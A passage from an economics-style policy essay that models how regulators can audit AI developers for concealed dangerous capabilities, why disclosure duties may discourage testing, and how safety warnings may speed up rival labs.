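| Maximum sanction doubled to 800 | 12.5% | 17.5 of 30 | 15.3 |
| Reporting cost halved to 50 | 12.5% | 17.5 of 30 | 15.3 |
| Audit cost halved | 25% | 7.8 of 30 | 5.8 |
| Only 10 models above the threshold | 0% | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Inspector committed in advance | just over 25% | 0 of 30 | 0 |

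Doubling the penalty makes matters slightly worse, because the inspector audits less and finds fewer of the hidden models. Leniency, which forgives part of the reporting cost, has the same effect. It reduces the audits needed for honest reporting when the inspector is committed, but here it reduces audits without making reporting any more honest. Making audits cheaper does help, because the inspector is then willing to audit even when few developers are concealing models.

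If only 10% of models are dangerous, the inspector audits no one. Even if every developer with a dangerous model conceals it, only 10% of silent developers are hiding something, and an audit is worthwhile only if at least 20% are. No penalty changes this, because developers that are never audited are never penalized. Regulators might well face this situation with a new danger that few models have and that only expensive specialists can audit. With 100 developers, an inspector who committed to audits in advance could still get all 10 with dangerous models to report by auditing just over a quarter of the other 90, or about 23. If a report is worth as much to the inspector as catching a developer that conceals, those 10 reports are worth the cost of 50 audits.

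Commitment also reduces the cost of auditing in the running example. The uncommitted inspector audits a quarter of 87.5 silent developers, or about 22, and catches between four and five. The committed inspector audits a quarter of 70, or about 18, and catches nobody. The number of developers caught is therefore a misleading measure of whether an agency's audits are worth the money.

### Whether penalties matter

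Tsebelis (1990) put this result in the title of an article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. He argued that economists following Becker had modelled the criminal's choice but not the police's. Once the police respond too, a heavier penalty reduces policing and leaves the amount of crime unchanged.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) replied in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that penalties have no effect on compliance only under narrow conditions. If the policy-maker moves first, as a committed regulator does, penalties matter again. Even when neither side moves first, the result holds only if choices are discrete (comply or don't) and changes in payoffs are small enough.

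Tsebelis (1993) answered in *Penalty and Crime* with two more elaborate models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one with several strategies. In both, changing the penalties still altered only what the police did. In *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had already agreed that policy analysis has to treat enforcement as a game between strategic parties, but found that whether the result holds depends on how the players are linked.

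*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx 2002) makes it clearer what counts as a small change, because it gives the offender several levels of compliance. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on safety (full compliance), 40, or nothing. The fine is 400 for spending nothing and 60 for spending 40. The agency values catching a firm that spent nothing at five times the cost of an inspection, but values catching one that spent 40 at only half that cost.

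Under Franckx's formulas, this firm never complies fully. It spends 40 with a probability of 89% and nothing otherwise, and the agency inspects about 12% of the time. Raising the fine for partial compliance from 60 to 200 changes only the inspection rate, which rises to 20%. Once that fine passes 240, spending 40 is no longer worthwhile, and the firm instead complies fully 80% of the time and not at all the other 20%. Franckx's results are therefore consistent with both sides, because small changes in a fine don't affect the offender's behaviour, but large ones can change which options the offender considers.

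These models also assume that the inspector doesn't care how large the penalty is, an assumption that matters more for the design of an agency. If the inspector's budget came from fines, and a catch was worth whatever the offender paid, doubling the penalty would halve the ratio of audit cost to catch value from 0.2 to 0.1, and concealment would fall from 58% to 26%. People may also reason less strategically than the theory assumes. Rauhut and Junker (2009) found that punishment did deter in the laboratory, and gave this explanation in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

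Tsebelis's result is unlikely to hold exactly for an AI developer, which has more than two options. It can also report part of what it found, delay reporting, or test less thoroughly. But a legislature that sets a large fine for concealment and leaves the agency free to decide whether to audit may still get less inspection than it expects.

### How much proof an audit must produce

The calculations so far assume that an audit of a concealing developer always leads to a penalty. In practice, an enforcer has to meet some standard of proof. A stricter standard lets more concealers escape a penalty, which lowers the detection rate, d, but it also protects honest developers by lowering the false alarm rate, f.

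A committed inspector with a lower detection rate has to audit more silent developers but still gets every report. If audits prove only 60% of concealment, the inspector needs to audit r/(d × s) = 100/240, or about 42%, of silent developers, instead of the 25% needed when audits prove all of it.

Imperfect detection also makes an inspector that decides afterwards less willing to audit, because each audit is less likely to catch a concealing developer. At a detection rate of 80%, the inspector audits only if at least 25% of silent developers are concealing, and the equilibrium share of dangerous models that developers conceal rises from 58% to 78%. At a detection rate of 60%, it would audit only if at least a third of silent developers were concealing. Even if all 30 developers with dangerous models conceal, they make up only 30% of silent developers, so the inspector stops auditing. This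 happens once the detection rate falls below two thirds.

Weakening the standard of proof would solve the commitment problem, because the agency would start auditing again. But no regulator should want this solution, because it would harm honest developers. An agency that gets credit for every finding, right or wrong, might also audit too readily. With a false alarm rate of 20%, it would wrongly find against enough innocent developers to justify its audits even if nobody in the industry was concealing anything.

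### Announced and secret audits of machine unlearning

In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of inspector in a model of compliance with machine unlearning requirements. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law may require a company to delete a user's data, but thorough unlearning makes the AI model less accurate, and outsiders can't easily see how thorough it was.

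The company chooses a level ε, which measures how far the model may still differ from one that never saw the data. A smaller ε means more thorough deletion and a larger loss of accuracy. The auditor chooses a number of tests, m, and the company must pass all of them. In the simplest version, the chance of failing is 1 − e^(−mε), so it rises with both m and ε. A company that fails pays a fine and has to delete the data to a minimum standard. The auditor wants fine revenue, low testing costs and thorough deletion, and two weights set their relative importance.

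With secret auditing, the auditor and the company choose without seeing each other's choice. With disclosed auditing, the auditor announces m first, so the company knows how intensively the auditor will test it, but not what the tests will find.

Lin and colleagues prove that announcing always gives the auditor a higher total payoff. In their simulations, it improved on secret auditing by up to 563% for the auditor and 41% for the company. (A headline figure of 2,549% compares disclosed auditing with an auditor that ignores the company's strategy altogether.)

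Announcing the number of tests can raise the auditor's payoff while worsening compliance. If she puts enough weight on revenue and cost, she announces fewer tests than she would have run in secret, and the company deletes less thoroughly. The paper's simulation values give an example in the simplest version of the model, with a request to delete 2% of the training data, a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and equal weights. An auditor who tests in secret runs about six tests, and the company chooses an ε of about 0.08, stricter than the required 0.1. An auditor who announces runs about three, and ε rises to about 0.12, which falls short of the requirement, but her payoff is still roughly 45% higher.

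Equal weights do not make deletion and money equally important, because the two are measured in different units. The deterioration from 0.08 to 0.12 matters to the auditor only as much as 4% of the cost of one test. With these values, she would announce more tests than she runs in secret only if she weighted deletion more than about 70 times as heavily as money.

This differs from the result for the silent developer, where a committed inspector audits at practically the same rate and gets full honesty. The ability to commit helps an inspector get more of what it wants, and the auditor in this model mostly wants revenue. Commitment could help a regulator get honest capability reports only if honest reporting were its goal.

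The model also leaves out much of what makes auditing a frontier developer hard. It assumes a single company whose characteristics the auditor knows, and it treats repeated tests as independent, though tests of the same AI model may well share the same blind spots. The experiments behind the simulations used a handwriting classifier with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training examples. They support the assumed shape of the trade-off between deletion and accuracy, but they don't show how big the benefit of announcing would be for a large language model.

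### Where commitment comes from

A legislature can take the decision away from the inspector by requiring it to audit a fixed share of below-threshold reports, chosen by public lottery. The requirement should be a rate, or at least a number of audits that developers can't track, because in the arms control games the inspectee complies only while inspections remain. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomising device instead of fixing the number of visits.

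An agency can meet a quota with shallow audits. If an audit finds concealed capabilities only half the time, the expected penalty from auditing 25% of silent developers falls to 50, and every developer with a dangerous model conceals it. The rule therefore has to specify what an audit includes.

Audits use money and staff that an agency could put to other work. If the agency has a separate budget that it can spend only on audits, this opportunity cost is close to zero, and it has little reason to stop when the audits find nothing. The problem then moves to the people who set the budget, who may decide after several years of clean audits that the programme is unnecessary. Reporting the number of dangerous capabilities that developers disclose, alongside the number that audits catch, would give them a better measure of what they are paying for.

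An agency that deals with the same developers every year also has a reputation to protect. Suppose an honest report is worth as much to the agency as a catch, which is worth the cost of five audits. Skipping the audits for one year saves the cost of 17.5 audits. If developers notice and behave the next year as they would toward an uncommitted inspector, the agency loses 17.5 honest reports, worth the cost of 87.5 audits. Keeping those reports would have required 17.5 audits that year, so the net loss is the cost of 70 audits, four times what the agency saved the year before.

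Reputation works only if developers can tell whether the audits are taking place. A developer that files one below-threshold report a year has a 42% chance of going three years without an audit, even if the agency keeps its promise to audit a quarter of all reports. The developer learns little from its own experience, so the agency would need to publish how many audits it carried out. A reputation that takes many years to build is also worth less if officials expect to leave soon, or if the most important models arrive before the agency has established it.

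Stationing outside evaluators permanently inside a developer greatly lowers the cost of each further check. If that cost fell to 2% of the value of a catch, the formula would give a concealment rate of about 5%, even without an advance promise from the inspector.

None of these arrangements has to remove all of an inspector's discretion. An agency can reserve some staff time to follow up tips from employees, which may be much better evidence than a developer's silence, as long as it does these audits in addition to the random ones. If they replace random audits, a developer that trusts its employees to keep quiet has less to fear.

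## Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The economic models so far assume that a developer knows what its AI system can do and only has to decide whether to report it. But a developer can also choose not to test, and a duty to report whatever it finds may make that choice more attractive. Before imposing such a duty, a regulator would want to know how much developers would disclose without one.

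### When silence gives a firm away

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that firms may reveal everything they know even if no law requires it. Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can prove it, and customers pay an amount equal to the score they expect.

1. If every developer stays silent, customers expect a score of 50 and pay 50. Any developer with a higher score would earn more by publishing it.
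2. Once those developers publish, customers know that the silent ones score below 50, or 25 on average. Developers that score above 25 now publish too.
3. The average among the silent falls to 12.5, more developers publish, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this unraveling. It happens even if developers aren't honest, as long as customers are sceptical. In the running example, the 70 developers with models below the capability threshold would prove it, and customers would infer that the other 30, who said nothing, have models that reach the threshold.

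Customers must also be willing to pay more for a safer model. They may not be if the model mainly endangers other people, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Some investors may even see a dangerous capability as a sign of a good product.

People may also respond weakly to what they learn. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality. Even those who saw full quality information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

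### Excuses for silence

Unraveling fails if a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Dye (1985) studied this case. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, notes that in later models, as in Dye's, disclosure is incomplete when the audience doesn't know how much evidence a firm has and the firm can't prove that it has none.

Suppose that only half of the 100 developers have tested their models, and outsiders can't tell which half. Of the 50 that tested, 35 have good results and publish them. The 65 silent developers are the 15 that know their models are dangerous and the 50 that never tested, 15 of which also have dangerous models. Outsiders therefore estimate a 46% chance (30 in 65) that any silent developer's model is dangerous. That estimate is far too low for the 15 that are hiding bad results and too high for the 50 that never tested, whose models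 have only a 30% chance of being dangerous.

A developer that has published some results can use the same excuse for not publishing the rest. In Jiang's main example, a hedge fund shows investors its recent returns but can leave out earlier ones, because investors don't know when trading began. The fund sometimes reveals early losses it could have hidden, because a very short record would look worse. An AI developer that publishes a few unfavourable results may likewise have left out others, and outsiders rarely know how many tests it ran.

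Another reason for silence is that disclosure can be costly (Verrecchia 1983). If publishing a safety score costs 10, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Customers then expect a silent developer to score 10, so they pay it 10. A developer that scores 15 would keep only 5 after paying to publish, so it stays silent.

In this example, good and bad news cost the same to publish. For a frontier developer, disclosure is costly mainly when results are above the threshold, and those are the results a regulator most needs.

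Even so, costs don't always prevent full disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both explanations as cases of one model, in which each firm privately knows its cost of disclosure and a firm with no evidence has an infinite cost. They show that all firms may disclose despite a positive cost if disastrous values are common enough that silence would suggest a very low value. They also fitted the model to company earnings forecasts, which contain much bad news that the simpler models would rule out. A regulator can therefore expect some developers, but not all, to volunteer bad results.

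### Requiring disclosure when tests cost money

A duty to disclose forbids firms to withhold test results, but it also changes how much testing is worth to them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2012) compares the two rules when firms must pay to learn about their own products. Each firm is a monopolist that initially knows only how likely its product is to be harmful. Testing costs more for some firms than for others, and customers can't see which firms have tested.

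In one numerical version of the model, a product has a 30% chance of being harmful. Without liability, the firm earns a profit of 100 if customers know the product is harmless, 25 if they know it is harmful, and 72.25 if they know only the odds.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 25 = 77.5 on average, about 5 more than the 72.25 it would earn without testing. The gain exists only because the firm can adjust its price to what customers learn. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes a good result and earns 100, but stays silent after a bad one and still earns 72.25. Testing is then worth at least 0.7 × 27.75, or about 19. It is worth more if customers are suspicious of silent firms, because any firm without a good result to show then earns less.

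A firm would therefore run a test that costs 6 if disclosure were voluntary, but not if it were mandatory. Society would benefit from the test in this example, because better purchasing decisions are worth about 8 to firms and customers together.

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information that firms already have. In the example of 100 developers, half of which had tested their models, it would reveal the 15 models known to be dangerous, and customers would correctly assign the 50 untested models a 30% risk. Under voluntary disclosure, customers assign all 65 a 46% risk, so they buy too much from the developers of the 15 dangerous models and too little from the developers of the 50 untested ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better overall, depending on whether the extra testing under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the bad news that firms withhold.

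The result depends on what tests cost and who benefits. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) assumes that testing is free, so under voluntary disclosure every firm tests and reveals what it finds. In Shavell's 1994 model, tests cost money, but sellers capture the whole benefit that consumers get from a purchase. Sellers therefore have the right incentive to test, and mandatory disclosure is always better than voluntary disclosure.

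The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on what a firm knows before it tests. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) models a policymaker who decides separately whether firms must disclose how hard they investigated and what they found. If a firm starts out knowing nothing about its suppliers' conduct, the best policy is to require neither. The market is then suspicious of any firm that shows no evidence, so the firm investigates to clear itself. Either requirement would lead it to stop investigating. If it had to disclose its effort, it could show that it had not investigated, and its silence would no longer look bad. If it had to disclose its findings, the market would take silence to mean that it had found nothing.

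The best policy is the opposite if the firm already knows whether its suppliers are good and lacks only proof. A firm with good suppliers can then show its confidence by investigating thoroughly, and a firm with bad suppliers can't safely do the same if it must publish what it finds. The policymaker should therefore require firms to disclose both their investigations and their findings. An AI developer may be in either position. It may have little idea before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold, but may know quite well once its staff have used the model for weeks. A requirement to disclose both tests and results does less damage in the second case.

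In these models, a firm discloses to buyers or investors. *Disclosure depends on who listens* (Friehe and Schulte, 2025) considers competitors as well as consumers. An AI developer has reason to worry about what its rivals learn from a warning.

### Strict liability and firms that cannot pay

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't care how risky the product is and pay the same price whatever the firm reveals. The firm also pays for the harm whether or not it discloses, so it has no reason to hide a bad result.

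(Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In the model, all firms take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear the harm and the choice between the two rules matters as before.)

Strict liability makes firms indifferent to disclosure, but it doesn't necessarily make them test. In the numerical example, a test is again worth only about 5 to the firm, because its only use is to help it set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms choose their precautions before they test, but an AI developer can add safeguards afterwards, which makes a test more valuable.

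Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model will do harm of 1,000 unless the developer spends 70 on safeguards. If a test costs 5, testing first and installing safeguards only if necessary costs 5 + 0.3 × 70 = 26 on average. Installing them without testing costs 70, and doing nothing costs 300 in expected liability, so a developer who is liable for all the harm will test.

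But if the developer has only 80 to lose, doing nothing costs it 0.3 × 80 = 24, so it neither tests nor installs safeguards. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and even a rich developer could be judgment-proof in a catastrophe.

The two disclosure rules are also no longer equivalent, because people who can't expect compensation want to know the risk. No payment can compensate someone who has died. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, so they couldn't have protected themselves by refusing to buy the product. Strict liability could still encourage tests for smaller harms that a developer can pay for, if courts can trace those harms to its model.

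Mandatory disclosure is also demanding, because the state must be able to find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, on the grounds that the state, unlike private certifiers, can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. These powers would help uncover a developer's formal evaluations, which leave records, but would be less useful for uncovering an engineer's suspicion that a model could do more if someone tried harder.

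### Tests that create evidence

A firm may avoid testing even if it has no duty to disclose, because the results can help an enforcer penalize it. After a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have discovered.

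Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, model a firm that must investigate a problem before it can fix it. Investigating makes the regulator more likely to find whatever the firm leaves unfixed, because investigations leave documents and give employees something to leak.

Suppose a violation causes harm of 100, and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at 333 so that an informed firm bears the full harm on average. If the repair costs 60, society would gain 40 from it, and a firm that knew about the problem would make the repair to avoid an expected fine of 100. But a firm that never investigates faces an expected fine of only 50, which is less than the cost of the repair, so a firm that can stay ignorant would choose to.

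Negligence rules only partly remove the incentive to avoid testing. They spare firms from fines for problems that aren't worth fixing, which removes one reason not to test. But a firm that doesn't test still expects to pay less than the cost of the harm it could have prevented.

Pfaff and Sanchirico would ideally impose a heavier fine on firms that didn't investigate, in this case 667 instead of 333. Since a regulator often can't observe whether a firm investigated, they propose three substitutes for the heavier fine.

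- **How the regulator found out.** A revealing internal document suggests that the firm had investigated, so the regulator imposes a lower fine when it finds one. In their example, 70% of detected violations at firms that investigated involve such a document, compared with 20% at firms that didn't. With the detection rates above, fines of one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times without one make both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the first multiple as one third, but its arithmetic requires one and a third.)
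- **Whether the firm disclosed.** A firm can't prove what it found unless it looked, so a discount for disclosure also rewards investigation. However, a firm might confess to a minor problem to draw attention away from a major one.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed the problem.** The regulator adds a fine for any harm that an informed firm would have chosen to repair. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this "inverse negligence". Under ordinary negligence, a firm that takes due care pays nothing and a careless one pays for the harm. Here the careful firm pays for the harm, and the firm that should have investigated pays extra. In effect the rule punishes ignorance, whereas US criminal policy on pollution is harsher on a firm that knew about the harm and didn't fix it.

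The first substitute would be awkward for AI because a developer caught with proof that it knew about a dangerous capability would pay a smaller penalty than one that never tested for it, which the public might well find outrageous. The third seems more practical, since a regulator could ask whether a competent developer would have run the test and acted on the result.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found a similar problem in companies that monitor their employees. Suppose employees commit 10 offences a year, the government detects 10% of them, and the company pays 1,000 for each one detected, for an expected total of 1,000. If monitoring halves the number of offences but raises the detection rate to 40%, the expected total doubles to 2,000. A company that is liable for all its employees' offences may therefore prefer not to monitor them.

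Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend a "composite" regime in most cases. Companies face high penalties, which are greatly reduced for those that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three still pays for the harm, adjusted for the chance of detection, so it has a reason to prevent offences. The reduction also makes the company's internal promises more believable. Employees may doubt that a company will report them if reporting only exposes it to punishment, but they have less reason to doubt it if staying silent would cost the company more.

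The same would apply to a developer that checks whether its teams are testing too weakly. If the checks only produce evidence for an auditor, managers have a reason not to commission them.

### A developer decides whether to test

In the running example, 30% of models are above the threshold, reporting a dangerous capability costs 100, and the maximum sanction is 400. Suppose a thorough test costs 5. A developer that tests and reports honestly expects to pay 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35. If the regulator audits a quarter of silent developers, runs its own tests and penalizes any unreported capability, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 0.3 × 0.25 × 400 = 30. The developer therefore doesn't test, even though this audit rate is just high enough to make an informed developer report.

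For a test that costs t and a share π of dangerous models, the audit rate has to reach

p = r/s + t/(πs).

The first term is the same 25% as before, and the second is 5/(0.3 × 400), or about 4.2%, so the total is about 29%. The second term grows quickly as dangerous models become rarer, because a developer has to pay for many tests that find nothing.

| Share of models above the threshold | Expected cost of testing and reporting | Audit rate needed |
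|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 29% |
| 10% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 6 | None is high enough |

In the last case, even a developer that is certain it will be audited expects to lose only 4 by not testing. Unless it has other reasons to test, it won't look for a danger this rare, however catastrophic it would be for others.

The figures also depend on an audit being as likely to find a capability without the developer's test records as with them. If it were only half as likely without them, the audit rate in the first row would have to rise to 58%. Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution would double the sanction for untested models, but 400 is already the most this regulator can impose.

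Developers have their own reasons to test, such as improving the product or protecting themselves from attack. If the result is worth at least 5 to the developer, it covers the cost of the test, and an audit rate of 25% is again enough.

This changes if the regulator punishes only developers that knew about a capability and concealed it. A developer that doesn't test then faces no penalty, so no audit rate will make it accept an expected cost of 35. More audits can even reduce testing. Suppose the test result is worth 20 to the developer. At an audit rate of 10%, it gains 20 − 5 − 12 = 3 by testing and concealing any danger it finds. Above 12.5%, it does better not to test. The regulator gets no additional reports, and the developer no longer learns of any danger.

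### Making ignorance more expensive

A regulator could require developers to test and penalize those that don't. It is easier to check whether a test took place than what a model can do. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly proposes, for automated decision-making, that an organisation that can't produce error data for a consequential algorithm be treated as having failed a minimum standard. Organisations would then have to collect the data to meet their duty to disclose it.

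A developer could meet a duty to test by running a weak test. Suppose a weak test costs 1 and detects a dangerous capability that is present only a fifth of the time. If the regulator punishes only knowing concealment, the developer expects to pay 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 7, compared with 35 for a thorough test. The regulator therefore also has to set a standard for the test, or developers who would otherwise not have tested will under-elicit capabilities instead. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz give another reason to set a standard in *Test Design*. When sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner could improve the information by raising the standard for passing.

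Penalties that ignore what the developer knew would also discourage weak tests. In this example, the thorough test is cheaper than both the weak test and no test at any audit rate above 29%. But these penalties also fall on developers that ran the thorough test the regulator wanted and still missed a dangerous capability. If a thorough test misses one dangerous capability in ten, 3% of all developers would face a possible sanction of 400.

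A composite rule in the spirit of Arlen and Kraakman would exempt a developer from penalties if it ran an approved test and reported the result truthfully. With this imperfect test, the exemption lowers the audit rate needed from about 30% to 27%, because testing now also protects the developer. The exemption has to depend on the quality of the test, or developers will use weak tests to claim it. It also must not be too broad. Guerrero and Innes, who studied US state laws on environmental self-audits from 1989 to 2003, found that limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

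Another option is to subsidize the test. A subsidy of 5 lowers the developer's expected cost to 30, so an audit rate of 25% is enough. For 100 developers, the subsidy costs 500. Without it, the audit rate would have to be 29%, which takes only about three more audits, so auditing is cheaper unless each audit costs more than about 170. If only 5% of models are dangerous, the regulator would otherwise need about 24 more audits, and the subsidy is cheaper once an audit costs more than about 21. For the rarest dangers, no number of audits would be enough without the subsidy. But subsidizing only the test does little if the regulator punishes only knowing concealment, because the developer would still expect to lose 30 by finding out whether its model is dangerous.

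If an outside body tests every model and sends the results to the regulator, a developer can't keep a model's abilities unknown by choosing not to test it. It can still make the test less effective by limiting access or withholding the tools that draw out the model's full ability, so the regulator would need the power to require both. Where outside testing is voluntary, a developer can also refuse it, and its decision depends on who will see the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may be more willing to host assessors if the findings stay unpublished, but that developers then face no public pressure to address serious concerns.

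In the running example, if confidentiality saves the developer 20 in lost secrecy, testing and reporting costs 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 29. This is slightly less than the expected cost of ignorance at an audit rate of 25%, so the developer tests without a subsidy or additional audits.

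## When a warning tells rivals about progress

So far, lost secrecy has been a fixed part of the reporting cost, 20 units out of 100. But how much a developer loses by going public depends on what its rivals conclude from the report and how they respond. A company that warns it has built a model too dangerous to release also tells its rivals about its progress. If they then speed up their own research, the warning could create more danger than it removes.

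Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, is an example of such a warning. The company announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. For many of the flaws not yet fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

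*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this announcement to introduce a model of how rivals react to warnings. The episode shows how a warning could speed up rivals, but not that this one did. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", and a week after the announcement OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models. But that programme had been running since February, and Ding says public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published test results in which Mythos Preview outscored every earlier model on a range of coding tasks, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning.

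There is somewhat better evidence that developers react to news of progress in general. According to Ding, OpenAI has said it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It was not responding to a safety warning, though.

### One message, two audiences

In Ding's model, a lab evaluates its own AI system and may obtain verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone that a rival could still match. Less advanced labs also find hazards, but less often. A lab with evidence can publish a warning or stay silent. Nobody would believe a warning without evidence, so other labs can't warn.

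Defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access, and their response depends only on the hazard. The rival also cares about the lab's progress, and it either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for instance by starting a training run earlier. A confirmed hazard gives the rival less reason to rush, because an accident would hurt both companies, but evidence that the lab is ahead gives it more reason, because it has more to gain by catching up.

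Ding's notation conflicts with the notation used so far (in the paper, r is the hazard and p is the probability of a hazard), so the table below defines a separate set of symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | share of hazardous findings that come from advanced labs | 60% |
| u | how likely the rival must think it that the warning lab is advanced before accelerating pays | 50% |
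| b | return to reporting: what a lab gains by warning, from the defenders' work and from any reward | 1, then 2 |
| Kₐ | what an advanced lab loses if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| Kₗ | what a less advanced lab loses if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| x | share of warnings after which the rival accelerates | to be found |

Each lab also has a cost of preparing the warning, which covers independent checks, removing sensitive details and coordinating with defenders. In the example, this cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. It covers much less than r, which includes safeguards and delay.

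Ding proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which labs issue any warnings. In it, the rival keeps to its planned pace after silence. It never accelerates after a warning if q is at most u. If q is larger than u, it accelerates after a share

x = b / b₁, where b₁ = Kₐ + (1 − q)u(Kₐ − Kₗ)/(q − u),

and after every warning once b reaches b₁. The theorem assumes that the rival would not accelerate without news, and that some labs always find a warning too expensive to prepare. In the example, b₁ = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4, so with a return of 1 the rival accelerates after 25% of warnings.

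An example with 1,000 hazardous findings, 600 by advanced labs and 400 by others, shows why the rival doesn't accelerate after every warning. If the rival never reacted, every lab with a preparation cost below 1 would warn, producing 60 warnings from advanced labs and 40 from the others. The rival would then want to accelerate, because the share of warnings from advanced labs would be 60%, above its threshold of 50%.

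If the rival accelerated half the time, an advanced lab would lose 1 on average by warning, which would cancel its return. Only 20 labs would warn, all less advanced, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival accelerates 25% of the time, an advanced lab warns if its preparation cost is below 0.5, and a less advanced one if its cost is below 0.75. Each group then issues 30 warnings. The rival therefore thinks a warning is 50% likely to come from an advanced lab, which makes it indifferent between accelerating and not. As in the inspection game, each side's behaviour keeps the other indifferent.

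So advanced labs report 5% of their hazardous findings and other labs report 7.5%, even though their evidence is equally good. A cost of disclosure also keeps some firms silent in Verrecchia's model, but here the cost depends on how the rival interprets the warning instead of being fixed.

With a return of 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. If the rival assumed that any warning came from an advanced lab, it would always accelerate in response. Even a less advanced lab that could prepare a warning for nothing would then gain 1 from warning and lose 1 from the rival's acceleration. Ding argues that the rival's assumption is unreasonable because less advanced labs have more to gain from warning, but this argument relies on a technical refinement of equilibrium that real companies may not follow. Once b exceeds Kₗ, this equilibrium disappears.

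### Rewarding warnings

If labs warn too rarely, rewarding them for warnings, with money or some other benefit, produces more warnings but also makes the rival accelerate more often. Raising the return on a warning from 1 to 2 doubles warnings from 60 to 120. The rival then accelerates after half of them instead of a quarter, so accelerations quadruple from 15 to 60.

The rival still believes there is a 50% chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab. A higher return to warning leads more advanced labs to warn, but the rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters just enough of them to restore the old mix. An official who checked the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of labs, and could easily miss that the race had sped up. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation records that every lab must file with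 an overseer.

The belief stays exactly constant only because there is one rival with one threshold. If rivals have different costs of accelerating, the belief rises with the reward, though by less than it would if the rivals' behaviour didn't change. The result that warnings and accelerations increase together is more robust. It requires that acceleration hurt advanced labs more than others, and that preparation costs vary in a way that meets a fairly mild condition.

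Whether the extra warnings are worth it depends on the accident risk. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and an acceleration raises it by 4. If a lab would lose 25 in an accident, the defenders' work alone is worth 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 to it, and anything above that has to come from a subsidy. With these values, the present example gives the following results for 1,000 hazardous findings.

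| Return to reporting | Subsidy included | Warnings | Accelerations | Accidents avoided, on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 45 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 90 | 34 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 120 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 180 | 135 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 240 | 240 | −2.4 |

The first row illustrates a general result. If a lab's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab itself, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely, even after accounting for the rival's reaction, because the lab wouldn't publish a warning that increased its own risk. This result may not hold if the lab benefits from warning in any other way, such as through publicity. If Anthropic's announcement was marketing, as OpenAI's chief executive implied, outsiders could infer little from the company's decision to make it about whether it made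 the world safer. The result may also fail if the defenders mostly protect the lab's own customers while the rival's acceleration endangers other people.

A subsidy can improve on the first row because the lab ignores the harm an accident would do to anyone else. The best subsidy is

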